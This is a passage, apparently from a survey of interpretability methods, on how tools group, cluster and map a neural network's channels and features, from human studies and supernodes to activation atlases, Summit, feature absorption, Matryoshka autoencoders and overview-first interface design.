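In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this for image networks with human participants. They compared single channels, which they call neurons, with features learned by non-negative matrix factorization, each of which is a weighted group of channels. They recruited 481 people for three online experiments and analyzed data from the 392 who passed the attention checks and met the other requirements.

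On each screen, a participant saw nine photographs that strongly activated a component and nine that barely activated it. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, and the participant had to pick the one that also activated the component strongly. Random guessing would be correct half the time. Each participant saw 40 components, either all channels or all features.

The researchers chose 80 channels from each network and matched each to one feature. For every channel, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most, factorized the whole layer's activations on those photographs into ten features, and kept the feature that was most often the strongest.

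| Experiment | Network | Correct with channels | Correct with features |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50, with matched subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16, with matched subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Matching the subjects addresses a flaw the team found in the first experiment and in earlier studies of this kind. If all the weakly activating photographs show monkeys, a participant can rule out a new photograph of a monkey without noticing what the strongly activating ones have in common. In the later experiments, the two sets of nine therefore showed, as far as possible, the same kinds of objects. The advantage of features on ResNet50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points, which means over a third fewer mistakes. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and judged that the correction had only partly worked.

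Features from later layers were easier to recognize than those from earlier ones, while channels showed no reliable trend across layers. People found ResNet50 easier to understand than VGG16 when they saw features, but found the two about equal when they saw channels. A reviewer who compares models by inspecting single channels could therefore miss a real difference.

This is good evidence that a well-chosen mix of channels has a clearer visual meaning than a single channel, but it doesn't show that a layer needs fewer entries. The researchers computed ten features for every channel and showed people only one of them, so a reviewer who wanted to see all ten might have more to look at than before. They also fitted the features to the photographs that most strongly activated a single channel, and left features for a whole layer to future research. Recognizing a shared pattern is also much easier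 than finding a fault. For language models, the comparable evidence in *Towards Monosemanticity* came from a single author, who rated 162 neurons and features.

### Supernodes made by hand

Learned features often need grouping too. In the acronym example, three features are active on the word "Digital", but in different contexts and with different capitalization. Only the initial D matters for completing the acronym, and all three features support the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues show them as one box, called a supernode.

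The researchers group features into supernodes by hand. Depending on the prompt, they group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar outputs, or have similar connections in the graph. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction.

The criterion for grouping features depends on the purpose of the group. In the "Michael Jordan" graph, one supernode combines features for the name "Michael", for Michael Jordan and for other celebrities. It also includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. That feature's overall behavior has little in common with that of the others, but it serves the same purpose on this prompt. The researchers tried to cluster features automatically by the directions in which the features write and by their connections in the graph, but no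 automatic method produced the full range of groupings needed for their explanations.

Supernodes are needed partly because a dictionary can split one function across several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They found "say during" features that were each active on some of the prompts, but no feature that was active on all of them. The features became more specialized as the dictionary grew. A supernode groups these features, but different ones may be active on the next prompt, so it is hard to tell whether the model is using the same mechanism.

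The type of dictionary also affects how much grouping the reviewer has to do. When the 18-layer model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with single-layer transcoders contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A graph made with cross-layer transcoders collapses them into features in the first layer. This saves the reviewer from grouping them by hand, but it can also hide real structure. The single-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which can't be seen in the cross-layer graph.

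Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how well the members of their supernodes belong together, and left readers to judge. They tested whole supernodes by reversing the activation of every member and recording what changed. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA" supernode, as expected from the graph. This supports the graph's connections between supernodes, but it is weaker evidence that the members of each supernode belong together, because one strong feature could produce the whole effect while the others did nothing.

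### Grouping by causes and effects

Hand grouping is slow, and two researchers may draw the boxes differently. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate it for graphs made of a language model's own neurons. Their method describes each neuron by its attribution profile, which consists of two lists for each prompt:

- how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation
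- how much the neuron contributed to each of the five most likely next tokens

Researchers who group components by hand usually look at the passages that activate a component most and the tokens it directly promotes. Arora and colleagues found that this method can miss causes much earlier in the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

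To compare two neurons, the method computes the cosine similarity of their input lists and, separately, of their output lists. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two similarities, $a$ and $b$, with the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. Three invented pairs of neurons, all of which respond to the word "Dallas", illustrate this.

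| Effect on the output | Input similarity | Output similarity | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both promote "Austin" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| They promote unrelated words | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One promotes "Austin", one suppresses it | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0 |

The method averages this score over the prompts where both neurons appear in the graph. Two neurons that never appear together get a score of zero. This is a weakness if a model uses different neurons for the same job on different prompts, as with the "during" features.

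Spectral clustering then uses the scores to put each neuron into exactly one group. It treats the neurons as points in a network, with the scores as link strengths, and divides the network so as to cut as few strong links as it can. It computes a few coordinates for each neuron from the matrix of links, so that strongly linked neurons end up close together, and then groups neighbors. The researchers set the number of groups by hand, at 64 for questions about state capitals and 20 for a set of prompts about medical advice.

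They judged the result by three measures:

- **Silhouette score:** whether neurons resemble their own group more than the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and around 0 the groups run into one another.
- **Variation in size:** the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their average. A high value usually means that one huge group has swallowed most of the neurons.
- **Opposite pairs:** the share of pairs within a group whose effects have opposite signs on every output considered.

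For 64 groups on the state capitals, four of the methods they compared scored as follows:

| Method | Silhouette | Variation in size | Opposite pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalized links | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalized links | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, links not normalized | 0.20 | 3.05 | 11.7% |
| Standard clustering (k-means) of the profiles | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |

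Normalizing adjusts for some neurons having many more strong links than others. Without it, the harmonic mean did not prevent opposite effects from being grouped together.

The chosen method does well on size and on opposite pairs, but its silhouette score of 0.19 is low. Many neurons lie nearly as close to another group as to their own, so the boundaries are partly arbitrary. The test for opposite pairs is also lenient, because two neurons that are opposed on "Austin" and three other words but match on a fifth don't count as opposites.

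Arora and colleagues also compared an expert's descriptions of groups with ones written by language models. They scored each description by how well another language model could predict the group's profile from it. For input lists, the average scores were almost equal, at 0.78 for the expert and 0.77 for the models. For output lists, the models scored higher, at 0.81 against 0.65, although their scores come from the best of 20 attempts. People had made the eight groups in this comparison, so the result shows that language models can describe good groups but does not test whether ADAG finds such groups.

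Switching groups off is a better test of the grouping. On "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Switching off a group labeled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. Switching off "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas", as though it had skipped the last step. Both results fit the labels. The team switched off 25 groups on this prompt, and only 3 changed the probability of "Austin" by more than five percentage points. A reviewer shown all 25 would therefore spend most of the time on groups that have little effect on their own.

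The medical prompts were a harder test because nobody had worked out the mechanism in advance. In the base prompt, a user complains of "ridiculous" advice and mentions five leftover pills. The model sometimes responds by recommending taking all five at once, and it gave harmful advice in 28 percent of 50 responses. When the researchers switched off a group of 13 neurons labeled "pills safety redirect", the rate rose to 88 percent, though more of the responses were incoherent. Doubling a group that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised the rate to 90 percent.

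Other groups clearly affected the answer, but in the opposite direction from what their labels suggest. Switching off "medication safety deflection" reduced the rate of harmful advice to zero, while switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56 percent, twice the baseline. A reviewer who relied on the labels would have expected the first change to increase harmful advice and the second to reduce it.

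### Grouping by behavior on test prompts

Probe prompting, the method behind the automatic Dallas graph with 458 features, groups features by how they behave when the prompt changes. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, has a language model list the concepts in a prompt, such as "Texas" and "capital", and write new prompts that keep the sentence structure but vary the content. The tool records where each feature is most active on each of these and applies fixed rules:

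- A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80 percent of the prompts is a detector for that word.
- A feature in layer 7 or later that mostly peaks on words like "is" and "the", just before the answer, is one that promotes saying a particular word.
- A feature whose activity is spread over a phrase stands for a relationship.

A reviewer who disagrees with a grouping can see which rule produced it and change the threshold. But the rules are language-specific, and the English version found no valid groups on a French prompt.

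Over five prompts, the selected features had an average completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.54, compared with 0.90 and 0.70 for the full graphs. These scores depend only on which features the tool keeps, so they don't measure grouping, although they are sometimes taken to. Birardi points this out and shows that three ways of grouping the same 39 features for the Michael Jordan prompt received nearly identical scores.

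To compare the groupings themselves, Birardi measured how similarly the members of a group behaved across the test prompts. Probe prompting scored 0.76, compared with 0.42 for grouping by neighboring layers and 0.13 for cosine similarity. Grouping by layers had the higher silhouette score, 0.71 to 0.12. Each method scored higher on the measure closest to how it forms groups, so neither result shows which groups reflect the model better.

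Changing Dallas to Oakland in the prompt was more informative. Of 39 features, 25 carried over to the new prompt, most of them from early layers. Groups such as "capital" and "containing" appeared on both prompts, while "say Austin" was replaced by "say Sacramento". A reviewer who has learned the shared groups can recognize them again, which was impossible with the 2018 groups.

The first version relied on such correlations. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Birardi and Paulo's *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, adds a causal test. It reports that, across 45,596 interventions swapping one entity for another in Gemma-2-2B, the labeled supernodes steered the model as predicted in all four factual domains studied. This supports the groups much more strongly than the earlier figures of 0.83 and 0.54, which the abstract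 no longer mentions. The test covers only short factual prompts on a small model.

### Letting a language model sort the descriptions

The simplest approach, used in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, is to give a language model the feature descriptions and ask it to sort the features into supernodes, without profiles or rules. On two-step questions about state capitals, this produced a supernode for the intermediate step (the state) in 97 of 100 prompts. By automatic measures, the groups were as interpretable as those made by people.

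The 97 is impressive for such a simple method, but the task is easy for it. Any language model has learned that Dallas is in Texas, so it can largely predict the groups before it processes the descriptions. Two features can also both have "Texas" in their descriptions even though one raises the score for "Austin" and the other lowers it. It is unclear whether the method would do as well on a mechanism that nobody anticipated, which is the case an auditor cares about most.

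Grouping may be more useful for triage. The same project annotated 200 graphs from Wikipedia prompts and had a language model flag those worth a person's time. An experienced reader needs about two hours per graph, so reading all 200 would take ten weeks of full-time work. A mistaken group does less harm here if a person checks the flagged graphs, but nobody checks the unflagged ones.

### When is a group real?

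A clustering algorithm returns as many groups as its user requests, even when the points are random. Groups with plausible names are therefore weak evidence that the model uses each group's members as a unit.

Features with opposite effects are a sharper test of a grouping method. Suppose a method groups two features by activation because both respond to the word "Dallas", but one raises the score for "Austin" by 3 and the other lowers it by 3. The group's total effect is zero, as with the cancelling channel described earlier. For someone who wants to know what determined the answer, the group is an artifact of the method. The 2018 activation groups can fail this way, as can any grouping based on descriptions that omit a feature's effects.

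A tool could warn reviewers by printing a simple ratio next to each group, the size of the total effect divided by the sum of the sizes of the individual effects:

| Effects of the members on "Austin" | Total | Sum of sizes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3, +2, +1 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| +3, +2, −1 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| +3, −2, −1 | 0 | 6 | 0.00 |

A low ratio would tell the reviewer to open the group before drawing any conclusion from it.

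Components that push the output in the same direction can still do different jobs. For example, features for "capital" and for "Texas" both raise the score for "Austin", but on a question about Oakland, the "capital" features stay active and the "Texas" features don't. Treating components as one unit is much better justified when they push in the same direction and also activate together across many prompts.

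Even then, whether features belong in one group depends on the task. The three "Digital" features can be grouped when the task is to produce an acronym, because only the letter D matters. If the task were to say whether the word is in capitals, the features might have opposite effects on the output, and grouping them would be a mistake. Because a supernode that is valid for one prompt might not be valid for another, a tool that saves groups for later use would have to repeat the test on each new prompt.

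Testing the members one at a time can also mislead, because other components can take over for the one switched off, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. To see how much the model depends on copying the name, a reviewer would have to group the backup heads with the heads they replace and switch them all off together.

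## Arranging components in levels and maps

A large feature dictionary has too many entries to read even after similar features are grouped. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has roughly 12 million live features, so groups of six would still leave about 2 million entries. A tool can put these groups inside larger groups. With ten entries under each heading, a reviewer could reach any of the 12 million features in eight steps. But each heading has to describe what is beneath it, and how well it does so depends on how the levels are made.

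| Source of the levels | What a parent stands for | What it hides about its children |
|---|---|---|
| The network's architecture (layer, channel, neuron) | the part of the network that contains them | for a layer, what they respond to; for a channel, where in the image it fired |
| Clustering after training | similarity by a measure that the designer chose | any difference the measure ignores, such as opposite effects |
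| Training of the feature dictionary | a general feature that is useful without the specific ones | which specific features belong to it |

### The network's own levels

A network's architecture provides exact levels for grouping its components. In an image network, every neuron belongs to one channel and every channel to one layer, so nobody has to choose a threshold. *ConceptTracer* (2026), an interactive tool, uses levels of this kind. It computes how strongly and how selectively each neuron responds to each concept on a list, and shows the results for the whole network, for chosen layers or for one neuron. A fourth view shows which neurons respond to a chosen concept.

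The tool also gives a p-value for each neuron-concept pair. With 1,000 neurons and 100 concepts, about 5,000 of the 100,000 p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance even if no neuron responded to any concept, so a reviewer needs a much stricter threshold.

Exact levels aren't necessarily informative. A middle layer of GoogLeNet has detectors for animal heads, printed text and people, but a reviewer can't tell that from the layer's name. A channel is a more meaningful parent, but the tool has to reduce its 196 activations to one number. If it takes the maximum, a channel that reaches 5 at one position and is 0 elsewhere looks the same as one that reaches 5 everywhere. If it takes the average, the first channel scores only 0.03 and is easy to overlook.

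### A map of what a layer detects

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, wanted an overview of everything a layer of GoogLeNet detects, instead of what it detects in one photograph. They built a map of small pictures in five steps:

1. Run a million random training photographs through the network and record the layer's activations at one random position in each. This gives a million lists of, for example, 512 numbers.
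2. Reduce each list to two coordinates with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar lists close together.
3. Lay a grid over the resulting cloud of points.
4. Average the original lists of activations in each cell.
5. Use feature visualization to draw an image for each average.

Each cell is also labeled with the class that its activations support most. In the map of one middle layer, animal heads fill the top left corner, with fur, legs, bare ground, beaches and water below them. Text and people are on the opposite side. A reviewer can see at a glance that the layer represents people in many ways, although very few of the network's 1,000 classes are about people.

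A cell represents the average of the activations that landed in it, and that average may not resemble any of them. Suppose half of the activations in a cell have 4 on a "wheel" channel and 0 on a "clock face" channel, and the other half have the reverse. The average is 2 on each channel, so the cell's picture would mix wheels with clocks, even if no photograph had activated both channels at one position.

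Smaller cells reduce the problem. A 20 by 20 grid averages 2,500 activations per cell, so 50 activations from a rare kind of image make up 2 percent of a typical cell. An 80 by 80 grid averages about 156 per cell, and the same 50 make up 32 percent. Some of Carter and colleagues' maps switch to a finer grid as the user zooms in. The user still has to decide where to zoom, though, and the coarse grid may show no sign of the rare images.

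### Faults that people found with the map

The maps helped their designers find mistakes in the network. For example, when they mapped the activations that separate "grey whale" from "great white shark", they noticed a detector on the shark side that seemed to respond to the red stitching on a baseball as well as to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network then classified the image as "great white shark".

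They then tried ten patches of this kind, each on 1,000 training images. The classification changed to the intended class for about 40% of images, and for about 50% when the researchers chose the most effective patch size and corner for each image. They also compared these patches with patches of random noise, which helped rule out the possibility that the patches worked only by covering the original object.

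This is fairly strong evidence for a display, since people used it to predict a failure that the network then made. But these people had designed the tool, and they say that not every comparison of two classes reveals such a patch. They also found the patches in maps restricted to two classes. They call the full map "a bit overwhelming", and it isn't clear that an auditor who started there would find the baseball.

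The map also covers only what the sampled photographs contain. If a particular sticker makes a network malfunction but appears in none of those photographs, the map has no cell for it. The layout depends on the projection's settings, and maps of different layers don't line up, so similar detectors can be in completely different places. *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (2021) addresses this last problem by aligning the representations of different layers, and even of different networks, before drawing them.

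### Why unrelated components can end up side by side

A flat map can't preserve all the distances between a layer's features. For example, if four unrelated features have directions of length 1 that are all at right angles to each other, any two of them are 1.41 apart. A flat map can keep only three of them equally far apart. If the tool puts the four at the corners of a square with sides of 1.41, the pairs across the diagonals are 2.0 apart, so the pairs along the sides look more closely related.

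The distortion gets worse with more features. If a tool draws 100 unrelated features on a page, the farthest pair will be at least nine times as far apart as the closest pair, however it arranges them, so some unrelated features will look like neighbors.

A map can even reverse which features are closest. Suppose three numbers describe each feature, and the tool plots only the first two:

| Feature | First number | Second number | Third number |
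|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Cat breeds | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Tax law | 3.1 | 0.9 | 5.0 |

On the map, "dog breeds" is 0.14 from "tax law" and 1.12 from "cat breeds". When the distances are calculated from all three numbers, they are 5.00 and 1.14, so "cat breeds" is much closer. A reviewer who trusts the map would look for a connection between "dog breeds" and "tax law".

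UMAP arranges points to preserve each one's nearest neighbors, rather than dropping numbers. But the map still has only two dimensions, so it can separate related features and place unrelated ones close together.

Paths across a map need similar caution. Carter and colleagues traced a path through the fruit region along which the fruits seem to change steadily in size and number. They note that they drew these paths on the finished map and don't necessarily know how the paths run through the original activations.

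### Summarizing a whole class

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) is a tool that helps reviewers see how a network recognizes a class in general without going through hundreds of photographs. For each photograph of the class, it lists the most active channels in a layer until they account for 3 percent of the layer's total activation (15 channels if the layer had 500, all equally active). It then counts how many of these lists include each channel.

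Summit also counts connections between channels. For each photograph, it finds the five channels in the previous layer that contributed most to each channel. The two sets of counts form a graph of the network, with a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand connections. Summit picks out the important part of this graph with Personalized PageRank, which scores a channel by how often a random walk along the connections visits it when the walk keeps restarting at channels that are often active for the class.

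The result is a diagram with one row of pictures per layer, which Hohman and colleagues call an attribution graph. Unlike the language-model graphs of that name, it describes a class rather than a single prompt, and it is based on counts of photographs rather than estimated effects on the output.

The best-known example is the tench, a yellow-brown fish. The early layers of its diagram contain many detectors for fingers, hands and people, but the first detectors for fish and scales appear in a middle layer. Hohman and colleagues checked the training photographs and found that most show a person holding the fish. For comparison, they looked at lionfish, which people don't hold because the spines are venomous, and the lionfish diagram had no people detectors.

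Summit concludes that the network uses people detectors to recognize a tench. The diagram makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. People detectors will be active on photographs of people whether or not they raise the score for "tench", and Summit doesn't measure whether they do. Cropping the hands out of the photographs and checking whether the score falls would test this directly. The method also scores a connection by the largest value it contributes anywhere in the image, so a connection that only suppresses the next channel won't make the top five.

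High activation isn't enough to show that a channel is important for a class. Five channels were strongly active whatever the image, including one that responded to the image's frame. They looked important for many classes, so Hohman and colleagues left them out and recalculated all the diagrams.

A class summary can also combine photographs that have little in common. Suppose 60 percent of the photographs of a fish show it in someone's hands and 40 percent show it under water. The summary would include both hands and water, and a reviewer might think the network needs both, although no photograph shows both. Hohman and colleagues report no user study, so it is unknown how often people make this mistake.

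### Clustering channels across a network

GoogLeNet has several detectors for dog faces in the same layer, and Summit shows each one separately. Park, Das and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroCartography*, cluster them so that the reviewer sees one "dog face" entry. (They call channels neurons.) Their method has two stages:

- **Same photographs.** For each channel, the tool finds the 200 photographs that activate it most. It puts two channels in the same preliminary group if these sets overlap enough.
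- **Same places.** Within a preliminary group, it compares where in the photographs the channels fire. Detectors for cars and roads often share photographs but fire in different places, so this stage separates them.

The tool measures overlap by dividing the number of shared items by the number in either set. Two channels that share 100 of their 200 photographs score 100/300, or 0.33. To avoid comparing every pair, it uses hashing, which puts similar channels in the same bucket with high probability. The chance that two channels with an overlap of $s$ share a bucket at least once is

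$$1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

With the second stage's settings, $r = 15$ and $b = 20$, two channels that overlap by 0.9 on one photograph have a 99 percent chance of matching, and two that overlap by 0.7 have a 9 percent chance. But the tool tests up to 100 photographs and requires a match on only one, so two channels that overlap by 0.7 on all 100 are almost certain to match. The grouping is therefore more lenient than the single-photograph figures suggest, and two channels can be grouped because they happened to overlap on one photograph.

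The clusters appear in a graph like Summit's, next to a map of all the channels. The map uses a different measure of similarity, placing channels close together if the same photographs often activate them strongly. A detector for dog faces can therefore be near detectors for furry bodies, even though they fire in different places in those photographs. Park and colleagues show one "dog face" channel that is far from the rest of its cluster on the map, surrounded by "furry body" and "furry head" channels. This separation reflects the different measures of similarity, but a reviewer might mistake it for a clustering error.

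Park and colleagues tested the clusters with 244 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each question showed example image patches for six channels, and workers selected those that belonged together, if any. Most questions used five channels from one cluster and one randomly chosen intruder. The rest used six random channels.

| Source of the set | How often workers wrongly included a channel |
|---|---|
| Clusters picked by hand | 6.1% |
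| NeuroCartography's clusters | 11.8% |
| Six random channels | 30.6% |

The automatic clusters are clearly better than chance, though workers were wrong almost twice as often as with hand-picked ones. People saw patterns in random sets nearly a third of the time (last row), so a pattern they see in any cluster may not be real. The test measures only whether the channels look alike, not whether the network uses them for the same purpose or whether the clusters help a reviewer find a fault.

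The clusters' importance scores and connections are averages over their members. If one channel in a cluster of ten has a strong connection of 10 to a later channel and the others have none, the average is 1, and the connection looks weak. The method also can't divide a channel that responds to several things, such as GoogLeNet's detector for cat faces and car fronts. *NeurFlow* (2025) handles such mixtures more directly by sorting what each neuron responds to into separate visual groups before it clusters the neurons. It then measures how the clusters affect one another. It describes a cluster by everything in the matching visual groups, so the description can be broader than what any single member detects.

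### Maps of language model features

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies maps to a language model, Gemma-2-2B. The model's dictionaries contain about 65,000 features for each of 26 layers, or 1.7 million in total. The tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, shows only some of them. The user loads a list of concepts, such as kinds of food and animals, and the tool retrieves the features whose written descriptions are similar in meaning to those concepts.

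The tool shows these features on a UMAP map and in a ball mapper graph. To make the graph, an algorithm picks some of the features as centers and puts every feature within a certain distance of a center into that center's "ball". Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are connected if their balls share a feature. By default, the tool shrinks the balls until none contains more than five features. The algorithm measures distances between the original directions, so projecting them into two dimensions can't create false neighbors in the graph.

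The graph and the UMAP map sometimes group features differently. Three features for music albums are in one node of the graph, and two of them are each other's nearest neighbors in the model, but the UMAP map separates them. Yan and colleagues use this example to show how a projection can hide a real relationship. They mention the opposite error, in which unrelated features appear together, only as a general risk.

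The graph can also make unrelated features look related when they are linked by a chain of overlapping nodes, such as the one that leads from computer science to mathematics. If each feature's direction is 30 degrees from the next, the first and fourth features can be up to 90 degrees apart, and directions at right angles have a cosine similarity of zero.

The concept list keeps the display small, but it also limits the tool to what the reviewer thought to ask about. Because the tool relies on feature descriptions, it may also miss features that are described wrongly. A search for "fox" returned features for Fox News, which are irrelevant to a reviewer interested in animals. Yan and colleagues don't report a user study.

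*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that uses a list rather than a map to show the 6,144 features of a model that sorts news articles into four topics. Users can rank the features by how often a particular mistake occurs among the articles that activate each one, such as the model choosing "business" for an article about science and technology.

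Five Ph.D. students who work on interpretability each used the tool for half an hour. They found the rankings helpful, but several wanted a level above individual features. One asked for groups of features that activate together and are associated with the model's errors. Ranking features by the percentage of their articles that are misclassified favors rare features. A feature that activates on two articles, both misclassified, scores 100 percent and ranks above one that activates on 400 articles, 300 of them misclassified. The table shows how often each feature activates, so an attentive user can notice this.

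### Dictionary size as a level of detail

Dictionaries of different sizes also provide levels. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The 4-million-feature dictionary had two features in its place, and the 34-million-feature one had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. A tool could show the single feature first and the eleven when the reviewer asks for more detail.

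However, researchers train these dictionaries separately, so the eleven features together may not cover the same text as the one feature. The larger dictionaries can also contain features with no parent in the smaller one. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features that had no counterpart in the corresponding part of the smallest dictionary.

No dictionary size suits every purpose. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders of different sizes and checked how often the most likely next token stayed the same. It stayed the same more often with larger dictionaries, and on half of the test prompts with the largest. But larger dictionaries also split features into more specialized ones. A reviewer who studied only one of the "say during" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, would see just part of what the model does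 to produce that word.

### General features with holes in them

Splitting would be harmless if the general feature still covered every case, but sometimes it is inactive in cases that a specific feature covers, which is called feature absorption. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for U.S. cities that is active for every city except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features.

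Absorption follows from how researchers train dictionaries. Suppose a model represents "New York" as the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for "U.S. city" and one for what is specific to New York. A dictionary can reproduce this sum exactly in two ways:

| | "U.S. city" feature | "New York" feature | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1.0 | 1.0, for the specific part only | 2.0 |
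| Absorbed | 0 | 1.41, for both parts together | 1.41 |

Training penalizes the total strength, so it favors the second solution. A dictionary that limits how many features can be active gives the same result, because the absorbed version uses one feature instead of two.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with spelling, where the right answer is easy to check. They found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" but didn't activate on certain words, such as "short", because a feature for that word had absorbed the first-letter information. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary didn't solve the problem.

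This is a serious flaw for an auditor because the gap is hard to see. The passages that most activate the "U.S. city" feature are all about U.S. cities, so the label looks right. An alarm based on a "deception" feature could miss a common form of deception that has its own feature. Showing the specific features underneath the general one would help, but only if the tool can identify which ones belong there.

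### Learning the levels during training

Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are an attempt to prevent absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), who describe them in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest might contain the first 2,000 features, the next the first 6,000, and so on up to the full set. Each one has to reconstruct the activations without the features outside it. If $m$ is the size of each nested dictionary, the training minimizes the sum of their errors,

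$$\sum_{m} \left\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i \mathbf{d}_i \right\rVert^2$$

while keeping the number of active features small.

In the New York example, suppose the smaller dictionary contains the "U.S. city" feature and only the larger one has the "New York" feature. If the city feature is active, the smaller dictionary reproduces half of the sum and has a squared error of 1. If the "New York" feature has absorbed the city feature, the smaller dictionary reproduces nothing and has a squared error of 2. The larger dictionary has no error in either case.

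With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of strength, the loss is 1 + 0.2 = 1.20 for the separate version and 2 + 0.14 = 2.14 for the absorbed one, so training now favors the general feature without the gap. In an ordinary dictionary, the losses would be 0.20 and 0.14, and training would favor absorption.

Bussmann and colleagues found that, on Gemma-2-2B, the method produced less absorption than ordinary dictionaries and its features isolated concepts better, but its reconstruction was slightly less accurate. McDougall and colleagues have since used the method for Gemma Scope 2.

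The nested sizes sort features into general and specific, but they don't connect a parent to its children. A tool still has to infer that "New York" belongs under "U.S. city", for example by checking that the "New York" feature is active only when the "U.S. city" feature is. Researchers also choose the sizes by hand, and the objective doesn't prevent absorption between two features that first appear at the same size.

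The smallest dictionary has too few features to represent every concept separately, so it can reduce its squared error by mixing concepts that often occur together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. If half of all mentions of U.S. cities were of New York, the single direction with the lowest squared error would contain about 0.6 parts "New York" for each part "U.S. city". A reviewer who strengthened the "U.S. city" feature to see its effect would also push the model toward New York.

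### Taking features apart again

Meta-SAEs find levels in a finished dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second, smaller sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first one's features. It approximates each direction as a sum of a few more basic ones, just as the first autoencoder does with activations. For instance, it broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

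This gives a feature several parents, which suits many concepts better than a tree. A reviewer could find Einstein under either scientists or Germany, whereas a method that puts each feature in exactly one cluster would list it under only one of them. But the sum is only approximate. In one experiment on GPT-2, it explained a little over half of the variation in the directions, leaving out much of what distinguishes the features.

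A parent of this kind also describes only a feature's direction, which doesn't show how the model uses the feature on a particular prompt. The Einstein feature contains some "Germany" even when the text is about relativity and nothing later in the model uses the connection. A display that marked "Germany" as active would suggest reasoning that may not exist. A researcher could test whether the model uses the connection by removing that part of the direction and seeing whether the output changes.

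Leask and colleagues also showed that smaller dictionaries lack information that larger ones contain, and that many features in the larger ones combine simpler parts. They concluded that sparse autoencoders don't produce a single correct list of basic features, and that researchers should choose the dictionary size that suits the task.

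## Moving from overview to detail

Levels and maps organize a model's components, but a reviewer still has to choose which ones to open. Most tools start with a summary and let the reviewer choose where to see more detail. Designers of other displays with many items developed this approach decades ago.

### Overview first

Shneiderman (1996), in *The Eyes Have It*, summed up this approach as "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". The paper prints the line ten times, once for each project in which Shneiderman had rediscovered it. With a feature dictionary, the sequence might go like this:

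1. The reviewer looks at a map of the whole dictionary (overview).
2. They enlarge the region with features about people (zoom).
3. They hide the features that are inactive on the prompt in question (filter).
4. They open one of the remaining features and read the passages that activate it (details on demand).

Shneiderman expected the last step to be easy once the earlier steps had narrowed the collection to a few dozen items. An overview with a close-up beside it allowed magnification by a factor of 3 to 30, and designers could add intermediate views to magnify further. If each zoom cut the number of items by a factor of 30, four zooms would reduce the 12 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary to about 15.

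The rule comes from experience building interfaces, and Shneiderman called it only a starting point. He also recommended that tools show how items relate, keep a history of the user's actions, and let the user save the results.

### Deciding what stays on the screen

A reviewer who zooms in on one neuron can lose track of where it belongs. *Generalized Fisheye Views* (Furnas, 1986) proposed showing everything close to the user's current focus, but only the most important items further away. Similarly, employees of a large company can name the heads of nearby departments, but only the vice presidents of remote divisions.

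Furnas gives each item $x$ a degree of interest, which depends on the item $y$ that the user is looking at:

$$\text{DOI}(x \mid y) = \text{API}(x) - D(x, y)$$

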